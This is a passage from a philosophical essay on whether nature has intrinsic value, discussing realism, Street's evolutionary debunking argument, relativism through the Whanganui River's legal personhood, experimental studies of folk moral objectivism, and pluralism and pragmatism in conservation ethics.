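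That last claim is true of everything people know. McShane adds to her example of water that people can use experience to justify their claims about it even if it existed before anyone had a concept of it. Value could likewise exist independently of human experience even if people learn about it only through experience.

Norton also accused Rolston of relying on Descartes' view of the mind, in which people are aware of ideas that represent things rather than of the things themselves. Attfield agrees that this view is wrong, and regrets that Rolston wrote of people standing in "some picturing relation to nature". But he thinks Rolston needs only the claim that statements can be true of the world, which many philosophers accept without accepting Descartes' view.

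Christopher Preston, another environmental philosopher, argued in 1998 that Rolston's position can accommodate Norton's criticisms. In a chapter of *Nature, Value, Duty* (2007), he proposed taking a "natural ontological attitude" towards natural values. The phrase comes from Arthur Fine, who suggested that people should accept the results of science as they accept everyday truths, without adding a theory about how those truths relate to reality. Similarly, someone could accept that the pupfish is valuable without claiming to see the world from outside human experience. This is an attractive way to avoid Norton's charge about access. But scientists largely agree on how to test their results, and Norton also asked how we can find out about value.

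Attfield's definition suggests that people learn that a thing is valuable by learning what it is like and then recognising that its nature gives them a reason to cherish or protect it. They need no special faculty, because they learn about the thing in ordinary ways and the connection with reasons is conceptual. This is convincing about suffering, because someone who knows what agony is like and sees no reason to prevent it seems to have failed to understand something. But it is not convincing about the cave, because a geologist could know everything about how the crystals formed and, without any confusion about words, deny that anyone has a reason to preserve them. Attfield would at least not claim that the cave's beauty has intrinsic value, because he counts the value of natural beauty as extrinsic, like that of a picture that makes appreciative experiences possible.

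Gilbert Harman raised a more general difficulty in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber thinks, "There goes a proton." Her observation is evidence for protons because a proton helps explain why she saw the trail. Suppose someone sees children set fire to a cat and immediately thinks it is wrong. To explain why he thinks so, we need to mention what the children did and how his upbringing and psychology lead him to respond to it. We do not seem to need a further fact that what they did was wrong.

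If Harman is right, his argument supplies what Svoboda's two worlds lacked. If value never helps to explain what people observe or think, then their observations and reactions are just as likely without it, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The difficulty extends even to Harman's example of cruelty, about which people are as confident as they are about anything in ethics.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that people often use moral facts to explain things, as when they say that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved. Sturgeon also suggested asking whether the observer would still have thought the act wrong if it had not been wrong. To imagine that the act was not wrong, we have to change something else about it, perhaps by supposing that the children were only stroking the cat. The observer would not have condemned them then, so the wrongness does seem to make a difference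 to what he thinks.

But this test depends on the assumption that burning cats is wrong and stroking them is not, and other assumptions give other results. An admirer of the Naica crystals can say that if the cave had not been valuable, it would have been small and dull, and nobody would have been in awe of it. Someone who thinks the cave worthless will reply that removing its value would change nothing else, because it never had any. So Sturgeon's test may reassure people who already accept a principle such as P1, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept it.

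The one exception is the view, which Rolston sometimes seems to suggest, that value is just biological usefulness. Usefulness explains a great deal. For example, haemoglobin spread among animals partly because it carried oxygen well. People can learn about usefulness as they learn other biological facts, but Elliot's objection still applies, because it is unclear why usefulness to an organism should matter to anyone else.

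### Whether evolution undermines claims about nature most

In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection has influenced human values. People tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Ancestors disposed to think and act in these ways would have left more descendants than those who were not. Street argues that realists must explain how these evolutionary pressures were related to the stance-independent truths about value they believe in.

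Realists can say that natural selection influenced people's values in ways that had nothing to do with the truth. But then it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values had ended up near the truth. Alternatively, realists can say that selection favoured people who grasped the truth, just as it presumably favoured people who could see a cliff edge. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who care about their children leave more descendants because their children survive, and saying that the parents have also detected a truth about what they owe adds nothing to the explanation.

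The tracking explanation does work for facts about what is *good for* a creature. People who could tell which water was safe had an advantage, and so did hunters who knew what deer needed and farmers who knew what harmed their crops. We therefore have reason to trust human judgement about many non-human goods. Street's dilemma concerns whether such goods are worth promoting.

The dilemma may seem to threaten claims about nature less than claims about people. The belief that one's own children matter has an obvious evolutionary explanation, whereas the belief that a desert fish or a flooded cave matters for its own sake does not seem to help anyone reproduce. In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer used similar reasoning to defend the principle of giving equal weight to everyone's good. They argued that evolution readily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives,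 but not why anyone would accept this principle, so the debunking argument does not undermine it.

But a belief is not reliable just because natural selection did not favour it directly. Concern for pupfish could be a by-product of the tendency to care for small, vulnerable things, and awe at the crystals a by-product of whatever makes people notice unusual objects. Some responses to landscape may have helped our ancestors choose places with food and water, so the evolutionary objection applies more strongly to Moore's mountains and rivers than to his general question. Street also argues that reflection does not free people from these influences, because they can assess a value only by relying on other values, which have the same kind of history.

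One realist response is that natural selection gave people general powers of reasoning, which they can use to discover truths about value, just as they use them to discover theorems that were no help to their ancestors. Such reasoning could reveal truths about the value of forests as well as people. The comparison with mathematics is limited, though, because mathematicians can usually agree on what counts as a proof, which is harder to do for claims about value.

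David Enoch offers a more specific explanation, which assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection tends to produce creatures that value what helps them survive, so it will have given people some true beliefs about value even though they never detected any values. This agreement between belief and truth is not a coincidence, because both are connected with survival. Street objects that such replies beg the question, because they assume the kind of value judgement whose reliability is in doubt.

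Even if Enoch may make this assumption, it supports claims about humans more than claims about nature. Selection led people to value their own survival and that of their relatives, so the assumption explains how they could be right about that, but not how they could be right about the cave, which is not alive. And if the survival of *every* living thing is good, then selection has left people wrong about most of what is good, since few of them care whether greenfly survive. A realist could choose a different assumption, for instance that complex order is good and that people evolved to find it attractive. But it would then be hard for the realist to object when other people choose assumptions that suit their own values.

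Katia Vavova has questioned whether Street's argument can begin without assumptions about value. If we set aside everything we believe about value, we have no idea what the truth is like, and so no reason to think that evolution led us away from it. If we keep some of our beliefs, we can use them to check the rest. People who do this will naturally keep the beliefs they are surest of, which for most of them include that pain is bad and that other people have worth. They will then accept that an unseen cave has value only if that fits with the beliefs they kept. This gives claims about human beings an advantage, which claims about other animals largely share. The advantage comes from how confident people already are rather than from evolutionary theory.

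Street's solution is to give up realism. She holds that truths about value depend on the attitudes of creatures who already value things, so there are no independent values that evolution could have led us to miss. On her view, whether people have reason to save the pupfish depends on what follows from their other values. Pister would have had such a reason, while someone whose values did not support saving the fish would not.

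## Relativism: value judged from the standpoint of a culture or a species

If Street is right that people's reasons depend on their other values, two communities that value different things might have different reasons concerning the pupfish, and neither need be mistaken. A constructivist can resist this conclusion by arguing that everyone's values would converge after enough reflection. A relativist accepts it, holding that claims about value are true only relative to a standard.

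### Truth relative to a standard

A standard here is a set of norms about what to care about and how to treat it, such as the norms that most members of a community share. A relativist can use this idea to say when a claim about a river is true:

"The river is valuable in itself" is true relative to standard S if and only if S requires people to value the river for its own sake.

Gilbert Harman compared moral relativism with the relativity of motion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and neither frame is the correct one. But the claim that she is moving is still about her, not the track. Similarly, the relativist's claim is about the river. The condition refers to people because norms apply to people, but it does not require that anyone benefit from the river. So relativism usually involves claim (b), that value has its source in human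 attitudes, but it does not support claim (a), that judgements about nature are implicitly about human benefit.

Versions of relativism differ over whose standard determines whether a value claim is true. On the simplest version, it is the speaker's. The claim then works like "It is dark outside", which can be true when said in Delhi and false when said at the same moment in Lima. Agent relativists use the standard of the people whose conduct is being judged, so the norms of dam builders determine whether it is wrong for them to build a dam. The philosopher John MacFarlane has developed another version, in which the truth of a single claim can vary with the standard of whoever is assessing it.

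### Two communities and one river

Suppose people who live along a river say it is valuable in itself and want it to run free. People in a town on the plain want to dam it and say it is valuable only for its water and power. Suppose also that both communities agree about how many fish the dam would kill and how much electricity it would produce. Philosophers would describe their dispute in different ways.

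| Theory | Do the communities contradict each other? | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | One of them, whatever either community thinks |
| Expressivism | They disagree in attitude | Anyone who answers takes a side |
| Relativism, speaker's standard | No | Both, if each judges correctly by its own standard |
| Relativism, assessor's standard | Yes | Each, as judged by its own standard |

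Realism implies that one community is mistaken, but not which one. A realist like Ross, who thinks only conscious states are good in themselves, would side with the town.

Expressivists can use Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude to explain how the communities disagree. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants disagree, even if they believe the same things about the food. Likewise, the communities' attitudes to the river cannot all be satisfied. An expressivist can describe those attitudes without taking a side, but when she says which community is right, she expresses an attitude of her own.

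A relativist who relies on the speaker's standard has trouble explaining why the communities seem to contradict each other. On this theory, someone from the town should be able to say, "What the river people say is true, but the river isn't valuable in itself," which sounds contradictory. The relativist can answer that the communities still have a practical conflict, since nobody can both dam the river and leave it free, and that they express it by contradicting each other. This is plausible, but it relies on the expressivist's explanation of disagreement. On MacFarlane's version, the communities do contradict each other, but a townswoman who accepts the theory has to insist that the river people are wrong while granting that, by their standard, she is equally wrong.

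Relativism also has difficulty explaining how a reformer could be right. If a community's prevailing norms determine what is valuable there, anyone who challenges those norms is mistaken by definition. Pister, who defended the pupfish in a department that mostly served anglers, would have been wrong until enough of his colleagues agreed with him. A relativist can avoid this conclusion by appealing to the community's deeper commitments, which its members may not have thought through. But then the community can be wrong about its own standard, and it becomes harder to say what that standard is.

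Relativism offers small communities little protection from powerful ones, because a powerful town's norms may permit it to flood a small community's valley. In his 1972 book *Morality*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams criticised a common form of relativism for claiming both that right and wrong are relative and that everyone, regardless of culture, has a duty to be tolerant. A relativist can favour tolerance, but only as part of a particular standard.

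### The Whanganui River

In real disputes over rivers, people often disagree about what the river is as well as how much it matters. Māori tribes, or iwi, contested the Crown's control of the Whanganui River in New Zealand from the nineteenth century onwards. Gerrard Albert, the lead negotiator for Whanganui Iwi, explained their approach by saying that they consider the river an ancestor (quoted in Eco Jurisprudence Monitor). The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* recognised the river, under the name Te Awa Tupua, as "an indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements, and declared it a legal person. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one of the two people who act in its name, and the Crown nominates the other. Collins and Esterling (2019), in *Fluid Personality*, call the Act the first legislation in the world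 to declare a river a legal person.

Legal personality does not show that the river is valuable in itself. Chris Finlayson, the minister who handled the settlement, told RNZ (2017) that granting legal personality to "a natural resource" was no stranger than granting it to family trusts or companies. A company can own land and appear in court, but that does not make it valuable for its own sake.

The Act also lists four "intrinsic values", but they do not fit any of O'Neill's senses of the phrase. They are statements about what the river is and how people are connected with it, and one includes the saying "I am the River and the River is me". People who accept that saying may reject the question whether the river's value is its own or theirs, which makes sense only if they and the river are separate. Kinship is a relation, so any value the river has as an ancestor is not Moorean intrinsic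 value. It can still be non-instrumental, because people do not usually care about their ancestors as a means to something else.

### Whether "cultural value" is a neutral description

An outsider who doubts that a river can be an ancestor may try to be respectful by saying that the river has great cultural value for the Whanganui people. This can change their claim, even though it sounds neutral. If it means that the river matters *because* they regard it as an ancestor, it implies that they are wrong about why it matters, whereas simply reporting that they regard it as an ancestor leaves open whether they are right.

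The difference affects what could make up for damage. If a power company harms something of cultural value, it might compensate the people who value that thing by giving them money or a new meeting house. But if the company has injured someone's ancestor, paying the descendants does not obviously make amends to the ancestor.

Such a translation had already narrowed the iwi's claim. The Crown acknowledges in the Act that litigants between 1938 and 1962 had to present their case under English law, as a claim to own the riverbed rather than a claim to the river as an indivisible whole. Courts found several times that the iwi had held the bed in 1840 under their own customs, but those findings were only about the bed, which the iwi did not regard as separate from the rest of the river.

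Outsiders also tend to redescribe only one side's beliefs. The news report *New Zealand river recognised as 'legal person'* (2017) described the law as combining "Western legal precedent with Maori mysticism". In an RNZ interview, Adrian Rurawhe, a member of parliament for the area, spoke of "a Whanganui viewpoint". Finlayson called the river a natural resource without saying from whose viewpoint, though a river is a resource only for someone who might use it. Relativists have particular reason to object to this asymmetry, because they hold that both descriptions depend on a standard. It would be fairer to attribute both views to the people who hold them, or neither.

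The Act contains both kinds of statement. The Crown acknowledges without qualification that the river is a living whole, but attributes to Whanganui Iwi the idea that people and river are inseparable. The Act also lists the river's value for tourism, gravel and electricity without attributing this to anyone. The mixture may have helped the parties to settle, since they could sign the same document without agreeing on what a river is. The Act does not affect existing rights to water unless it expressly provides otherwise, and *Fluid Personality* criticises the settlement because it still excludes Māori ownership of freshwater.

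Saying that the river's ancestry is "true for them" is not neutral either. People usually say this about beliefs they do not share, and the iwi would presumably not accept it as a summary of what they believe. An outsider can avoid the problem by reporting the belief in the iwi's own terms and, if it matters, saying separately whether she accepts it.

Williams thought relativism was most plausible for outlooks that people today could not adopt, such as a Bronze Age chief's. In "The Truth in Relativism", from the mid-1970s, he called our confrontation with such outlooks "notional", and thought there was little point in asking whether they were right. He contrasted this with a "real" confrontation, in which a group could live by either outlook. The Whanganui dispute seems real in this sense, since some New Zealanders know both outlooks well and both sides had to decide what would happen to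 the same river. Telling the two sides that each was right by its own standard would not have helped them decide.

### A human standpoint and a human subject matter

Critics who say that intrinsic value is only human value usually mean the values of the whole species. They could be relativists of an unusual kind, who replace the community's standard with a human one:

"The river is valuable in itself" is true if and only if the human standard requires people to value the river for its own sake.

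This assumes that there is one human standard, which the Whanganui dispute makes doubtful. If humans disagree about rivers even after reflection, the critic has to say whose values count as human, and relativism about the species turns back into relativism about communities. Even if there is a single standard, it might require people to value the river for its own sake, in which case the critic should agree that the river has non-instrumental value.

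In his 1992 essay "Must a Concern for the Environment Be Centred on Human Beings?", Williams argued that environmental questions are human questions, which people must answer with values they can understand and live by. But he denied that those values must all be about human interests. He suggested, for example, that respect for nature includes a kind of fear of treating too lightly something we did not make and cannot control. As far as we know, only people have this attitude, but it is not a concern for human welfare.

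Williams went further in a later essay, "The Human Prejudice". He imagined well-meaning and intelligent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the world would be better without us. He thought it would be fair to ask a human who agreed with them, "Which side are you on?" He was defending loyalty to one's own species. Such loyalty does not follow from the fact that people judge from a human standpoint, because someone could accept that all her values are human ones and still think the aliens had a point.

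In his 2011 chapter "The View from Somewhere", the philosopher Kevin DeLapp discussed anthropocentrism as the metaethical question of whether the truth of moral claims depends on something human, such as our sensibility. This is separate from the question of whether only humans matter for their own sakes, since an emotivist can still favour wild ecosystems for their own sakes.

Some definitions of anthropocentrism obscure this. In the master's thesis *The Value of the Valuer*, Jastrzębski (2018) defines it as the view that things have value because humans stand in some relation to them, such as caring about them. By that definition, someone who thinks the pupfish is valuable because Pister loved it for its own sake and someone who values fish only as food both hold anthropocentric views. Jastrzębski accepts that the definition covers some views that other writers call non-anthropocentric,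 but it groups together people who would treat the fish very differently.

Human concepts can be about non-human things, just as a court that conducts its business in English can hear a case about a shipwreck off Peru. A standpoint can still distort a subject, as in the Whanganui litigation, where English law had no category for the claim the iwi wanted to make. Human concepts may similarly leave out something that matters about rivers or bats, which is a reason to improve them. Worrying about what they leave out would make no sense if they could only be about humans.

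### Whether language removes the distinction

Some philosophers think the human standpoint has more radical consequences. Rolston distinguishes *autonomous* intrinsic value, which nature has by itself, from *anthropogenic* intrinsic value, which people generate when they value nature for its own sake. An argument inspired by Wittgenstein's later work denies that there is any real difference:

1. People can think and talk about nature only in a human language.
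2. So they cannot compare what they say about nature with nature as it is apart from language.
3. So calling a river's value "autonomous" can only mean that, by the rules of our language, it is correct to say that the river is valuable in its own right.
4. Calling the value "anthropogenic" means that our practice of valuing makes this correct.
5. So the two expressions describe the same value.

The conclusion is attractive because it lets people say that nature is valuable in its own right without believing in values beyond human life. They can even treat this value as part of the human good, much as O'Neill does when he compares care for nature with friendship.

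But if this argument worked, it would also show that rivers depend on our language, and rivers, like the water in McShane's example, existed before anyone had words for them. We can also draw Rolston's distinction within our language by asking whether a river would be valuable if nobody had ever been disposed to value it. The answer can be yes if its value is autonomous, but it is no if its value depends on the responses of people in the world it belongs to.

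The argument is stronger against more sophisticated theories. Expressivists and defenders of the rigidified definition can also say that the river would be valuable in a world where nobody ever cared, so this question does not separate them from realists. They still disagree with realists about what explains the truth of that judgement, or whether it needs explaining. Someone who thinks language settles such matters may find that disagreement empty. But this needs an argument, and the fact that philosophers conduct the disagreement in a human language is not enough to show it.

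### What people believe about moral truth

Realists sometimes claim that ordinary people share their view. David Brink argued in 1989 that moral inquiry is realist, and that this gives us some reason to accept realism unless there are strong objections to it. Mackie's argument also depended on ordinary moral claims being about objective values, and Goodwin and Darley's experiments seemed to support both philosophers.

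*Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) describes how the 2008 experiments worked. Participants gave their opinions on statements such as the claim that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. The researchers then told them that someone else had disagreed, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken, possibly neither of them was mistaken, or they might be mistaken themselves. The researchers counted only the first answer as objectivist. In another test, participants classified each statement as true, false, or "an opinion or attitude".

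Both tests have problems. A person who admits that she might be mistaken seems to believe that there is something to be mistaken about, so her answer is not evidence of subjectivism. And someone can call a statement an opinion because people disagree about it, while still thinking that one of them is right. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin also criticize similar tests that Goodwin and Darley used in 2012. They argue that a constructivist, too, can say that moral questions have correct answers and that people who disagree cannot both be right, so these answers do not show that someone believes in stance independence.

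The results were also more mixed than the main finding suggests. Goodwin and Darley interpreted almost 30% of responses to the question about disagreement and almost 50% of the classifications as subjectivist. Most people treated the badness of the robbery as objective, but not the permissibility of stem cell research. When researchers later let participants decide which statements were moral, the share of objectivist answers ranged from 5% to 85%, depending on the statement.

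More recent studies suggest otherwise. Pölzler and Wright report that when they offered people a wider choice of anti-realist views, 87% of responses to abstract questions and 92% of responses to concrete ones were anti-realist. In their *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), many participants thought that the truth of a moral sentence depends on both their own moral beliefs and the dominant beliefs in their culture. This view is close to relativism, but it is unclear what these participants would say about someone like Pister, whose beliefs differed from those of the people around him.

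A 2011 study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues seems especially relevant to the river. It found that people gave more relativist answers when the disagreement was with a member of a remote warrior tribe, or with an alien who cared only about making pentagons. But according to *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), later research suggests that participants assumed these distant judges had not fully understood the acts in question. If so, their answers may have reflected that charitable assumption rather than relativism.

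Moss and colleagues offer another reason for caution, proposing that people use such answers to show how much disagreement they will tolerate. In their experiments, participants saw relativists as more tolerant and empathetic, and objectivists as more morally serious. On this account, a campaigner who says that a forest's value is objective may partly be telling her allies that she will not compromise. The evidence is incomplete, however, because participants' answers did not change when they were told they would be evaluated by someone who agreed or disagreed with them.

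These results weaken Brink's argument. They also weaken Mackie's, since claims that do not aim at objective truth cannot fail in the way he described. The results are less informative about the value of caves and rivers because, as Pölzler and Wright note, researchers have often asked only about actions. Someone who treats the wrongness of robbery as objective might still think that a river's value depends on who is judging it.

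### Whether belief in realism makes people more generous

If belief in realism makes people act better, environmentalists might have a practical reason to encourage it. The main evidence is a donation experiment in *Moral realism as moral motivation* (Young and Durwin, 2012). Durwin canvassed for a children's charity in greater Boston, and 138 people stopped to talk. He asked 46 of them a "realist" question, whether some things are just right or wrong everywhere, and 45 an "anti-realist" question about culture and upbringing, while the other 47 heard neither. Only the realist question made a difference, doubling the donation rate.

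The samples were small, and Durwin knew the hypothesis while asking people to donate. He also assigned the questions in sequence, not at random. Young and Durwin report the same basic pattern with canvassers who did not know the hypothesis, which answers the most obvious worry, that Durwin's knowledge influenced the results.

Their second experiment was online, with random assignment and 191 participants in the analysis. Participants said how much of a possible $20 they would consider giving to a charity of their choice. They named an average of $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after a reworded anti-realist question, and $6.17 after a question about online research. But these were statements about what people would give, and the experiment did not replicate the main finding from the street. About 80% of the realist group said they would give something, compared with about 90% of each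 of the other groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the realist question seems to have raised the amounts people named without making more of them willing to give.

Even if the effect is real, it may have nothing to do with realism, since anti-realists can also answer yes to the "realist" question. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin conclude that the experiment compared universalism, the view that some moral standards apply everywhere, with relativism. To test belief in realism, researchers would need a question that divides realists from other universalists, such as whether cruelty would still be wrong if every possible judge approved of it after full reflection, but this would probably be hard to ask in street canvassing.

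Rai and Holyoak (2013), in *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior*, also compared relativism with universalism, which they called absolutism. People who had read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation were more likely to cheat in a raffle than people who had read an absolutist argument against it or people in a control group. However, an argument for tolerating a harmful practice might weaken people's scruples whether or not it is relativist. A second experiment avoided this problem by using definitions of morality instead. People who read an absolutist definition said they were less willing to commit petty theft than people who read a relativist one, but the experiment did not measure what they actually did. The findings also do not fit well with the Boston experiment, where people who heard the relativist question were no less generous than people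 who heard no question.

No independent replication of the donation experiment seems to have been published. Young and Durwin cited a related 2008 study in which people cheated less after listing the Ten Commandments, and suggested that such moral reminders might work by making people think of morality as real. Medical Xpress' *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018) reported that 19 laboratories with 4,674 participants could not reproduce that result. This is a reason not to rely heavily on one small study of how a brief prompt changes moral behaviour, though it does not refute the donation experiment, which used a different prompt and measured giving instead of cheating.

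Stronger motivation would not always help forests. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin point out that someone who thinks environmental regulations are unjust would presumably fight them harder if realism strengthened her resolve.

### Whether realists are slower to change their minds

Schwenkenbecher and Rubin suggest that belief in realism may even hinder environmentalists, who want people to revise familiar ideas about harm and responsibility. Goodwin and Darley (2012) found that the more objective people considered one of their moral beliefs, the less likely they thought they were to ever give it up, the less comfortable they were with people who disagreed, and the more inclined they were to think those people immoral.

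These are correlations, as Schwenkenbecher and Rubin acknowledge, and they have other possible explanations. People tend to treat their strongest beliefs as the most objective, and strong beliefs are hard to give up whatever one thinks about metaethics. An unwillingness to listen may also encourage objectivism, rather than result from it. Moss and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people gave less objectivist answers after a cooperative discussion than after a competitive one. And people's predictions about whether they will change their minds are not very good evidence of whether they do.

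Schwenkenbecher and Rubin also make a conceptual argument. Many anti-realists think moral discussion is meant to help people cooperate, so disagreement is itself a reason to look for common ground. Realists think it is meant to find the truth, and a realist who feels sure of the truth need not care that others disagree. But a realist who is unsure has a reason to listen that a relativist lacks, because the other side may have noticed something about the river that she has missed. A relativist who has judged correctly by her own standard has nothing more to learn about the river's value, though she may still have to negotiate over the dam.

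## Pluralism, pragmatism and whether the question can be set aside

The communities that disagreed about the dam could negotiate without agreeing on what makes a river valuable. Some philosophers think environmentalists should usually do the same and stop arguing about intrinsic value. Others think there are several basic values, so that human welfare and the survival of a species can each matter in their own right. People call both views pluralist, but the word covers at least three positions:

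- Pluralism about values: there are several basic values, none of which matters only because of another.
- Pluralism about kinds of value: things can be valuable in different ways, for instance as means or for their own sake.
- Pluralism about public reasons: people can support the same policy for different reasons, and need not settle whose reason is best.

Someone can hold one of these views without the others. A hedonist believes in one basic value, because she thinks only pleasure is worth having for its own sake. But she recognises two kinds of value, because she thinks medicine is valuable as a means. She may also campaign for a forest alongside people who defend it because God made it.

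### When basic values conflict

We can test whether a value is basic by holding the others fixed. Suppose people and animals fare equally well on two islands, but on one, a shrub found nowhere else has died out and a common plant has replaced it. If the loss still seems bad, its effects on people or animals can't be the reason, and a pluralist may conclude that the existence of species is a separate basic value. Ross was also a pluralist, but he would have rejected this conclusion because everything on his list of goods involved conscious beings. So pluralists can disagree about whether anything non-human belongs on the list.

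Now suppose the shrub is still alive, but goats that sailors brought to the island are eating its seedlings. The wardens have four options.

| Option | Human welfare | Animal welfare | Existence of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the goats alone | No cost | The goats live | The shrub dies out |
| Fence off the shrubs | Uses money the islanders need for a clinic | The goats live | The shrub probably survives |
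| Shoot the goats | Modest cost | The goats die, mostly quickly | The shrub recovers |
| Poison the goats | The same modest cost | The goats die over several days | The shrub recovers |

A pluralist can rule out poison, which is worse for the goats than shooting and no better in any other respect. In general, if one option is at least as good as another on every basic value and better on one, it is better overall. But this rule doesn't rank the remaining three options, because each is better than each of the others in some respect.

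In 1986, Joseph Raz gave a reason to doubt that these options must be equally good. If shooting and fencing were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better option, so shooting with slightly more accurate rifles would be better than fencing. Yet most people who were torn before would still be torn. This may be because the two options cannot be measured on a common scale, but people would also stay torn if one option were better by a clear margin and they couldn't tell which.

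Pluralism therefore leaves the decision to the wardens, but it affects how they should think about it. If they shoot the goats, the deaths are a real loss even if shooting was the right choice, so they have a reason to pay more for a quicker method. Someone who cared only about species would not have that reason. The table may also omit some relevant values, such as fairness. Vucetich, Bruskotter and Nelson (2015), in *Evaluating whether nature's intrinsic value is an axiom of or anathema to conservation*, ask whether killing cowbirds to protect warblers is fair, given that cowbirds owe much of their abundance to people, and a similar question applies to the goats, which did not choose to come to the island.

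None of this makes value relative to a standard. A realist can hold that either shooting or fencing is in fact better, or that in fact neither is. Pluralism is also compatible with claim (b), that value has its source in human attitudes, since one person can care about several things for their own sakes.

### Callicott's case for a single theory

Callicott attacked pluralism in "The Case against Moral Pluralism" (1990). His main target was the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who had suggested using different moral frameworks for different problems, much as people use different maps of the same territory. Callicott objected that moral theories come with beliefs about what people and the world are like. Kant's ethics depends on seeing people as rational and autonomous, and Bentham's on seeing them as seekers of pleasure. Someone who reasons like Kant about her neighbours and like Bentham about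 goats would have to keep switching between these beliefs. Callicott also worried that when the theories conflict, a pluralist has no principled way to choose between them and will be tempted to pick whichever suits her.

Callicott's alternative was a single theory of moral feeling, drawn from Hume, Darwin and the conservationist Aldo Leopold, in which duties arise from belonging to communities. People belong to families, nations and humanity, and also to a "biotic community" of soils, waters, plants and animals. He later added rules for conflicts between these duties. Duties to closer and older communities generally come first, but stronger interests can override them.

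Peter Wenz replied in 1993 that this argument works only against what he called extreme pluralism, switching between whole theories. A moderate pluralist has one theory with several independent principles. The wardens, for example, can recognise three basic values without changing their view of human nature each time they turn from the goats to the shrub. Wenz thought Callicott's own theory was moderately pluralist because it includes duties to several communities.

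Callicott's rules also do less to settle conflicts than they seem to. To apply them on the island, the wardens would have to decide whether the shrub's survival is a stronger interest than the goats' lives, which is the comparison they already found hard. His worry about picking the convenient answer is more serious. If the wardens give great weight to rare species when goats threaten them but very little when the islanders' pet cats do, they need to explain the difference. But pluralists can accept this demand for consistency.

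### The proposal to drop intrinsic value

Environmental pragmatists want philosophers to spend less time on such theories and more on helping people agree about what to do. Several have proposed that philosophers stop talking about nature's intrinsic value altogether. McShane opposes the proposal but identifies several arguments for it.

Anthony Weston and Bruce Morito argue that intrinsic value does not fit what ecologists have learned. Ecologists describe living things as interdependent, so it seems odd for environmentalists to insist on values that stand alone. Morito (2003), in *Intrinsic Value*, calls the concept an "albatross" for the ecological approach. Weston proposes an "ecology" of values instead, in which values depend on one another and on people's beliefs and choices.

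This is a reasonable objection to Moorean intrinsic value, but not to non-instrumental value, which can depend on relations. Someone can value a wetland for its own sake partly because of how its plants and birds depend on one another. Weston is probably right that people's values support one another, as when a love of birds leads someone to care about marshes. But that person may then come to love the marsh itself, and the fact that this love began with birds doesn't make the marsh only a means.

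Another argument is about persuasion. Andrew Light thinks claims about intrinsic value are unlikely to move the public, and that what nature does for human well-being is much more likely to. Norton worries that such claims will also fail to persuade specialists in other fields, particularly economists, who tend to assume that all value is value to humans. Economists have tried to compromise with environmentalists by measuring "existence value", which is roughly what people would pay for something to exist even if they never use or see it. McShane thinks these efforts have had mixed results. One problem is that a person may offer $20 to save a fish purely for the fish's sake, but the $20 measures how much the fish's survival matters *to her*, compared with other things she could buy. If she became poorer, she might offer only $5 without thinking the fish any less valuable.

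One can also avoid the metaphysics while keeping the phrase "intrinsic value". Morrow hopes people can agree that biodiversity has intrinsic value in her weak sense, which a realist and an expressivist could both accept.

### Whether the policies converge

Norton's best-known argument for setting the question aside is his convergence hypothesis, which he put forward in 1991. In a later reply to McShane, he describes it as the claim that those who appeal to human values and those who appeal to nature's intrinsic value should advocate the same policies, provided that human values are interpreted broadly enough and intrinsic value is interpreted reasonably. People need fisheries and clean water. They also find beauty and religious inspiration in wild places, and future generations will need all of this too. If concern for people over the long term already justifies protecting nature, an appeal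 to intrinsic value looks unnecessary and may divide environmentalists.

How plausible the convergence hypothesis is depends on what counts as a human value. If human values include people's concern for other species for their own sakes, convergence is almost guaranteed, but then human values already include non-instrumental ones. If they include only benefits to people, the hypothesis is a substantial claim that could be false.

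The argument that human interests justify protecting species is most doubtful for species that hardly anyone would miss. In *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, Callicott cites the biologist David Ehrenfeld's point that most threatened species are insects rather than tigers and elephants. The rarest species are also usually the least important ecologically, because there are so few of them. Callicott thinks the biosphere would work just as well without the Devil's Hole pupfish. Vucetich and colleagues add that the American chestnut once benefited people greatly but is now too scarce to do so, and that people who have never known a species in abundance may not notice what they have lost. A rare species might turn out to be useful one day, but they expect the profits from exploiting its habitat to outweigh this slim chance almost always.

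Norton has an answer that does not rely on ecological services. He agreed with Thoreau that careful observation of other species can help people to live better, which makes species a "moral resource" for improving their values. But this seems to give people a reason to preserve many species rather than every one. There are several hundred thousand known species of beetle, and if a housing estate destroyed one of them, people could still learn from the others.

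A better reply is that governments cannot reliably judge, one species at a time, which ones people need. Biologists don't know what most insects do, and developers have a motive to underestimate what will be lost, so a general rule against causing extinctions might serve people better than case-by-case decisions. That makes convergence plausible for general policies, but less plausible when protecting a species is expensive and biologists know enough to be confident that nobody needs it, as with the pupfish and the farmers who wanted the groundwater.

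Even complete agreement about policy would not show which side was right about value. According to Norton, McShane grants convergence for the sake of argument but maintains that the two theories would still differ in effectiveness, because people would act from different motives. Someone who protects a marsh because it prevents floods may lose interest once the town builds a flood wall.

### The right reasons and the burden of proof

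Callicott makes a related point using slavery. He imagines Abraham Lincoln trying to persuade slaveholders that freeing their slaves would save them money. They could lay off hired workers in slack seasons, and they would no longer have to pay for guards or worry about revolts. Lincoln could even have called abolition a moral resource that would give slaveholders a chance to improve their values. If these arguments had worked, they would have prevented a terrible war, but they would have left out the main thing wrong with slavery. Callicott does not object to using such arguments alongside the right reasons.

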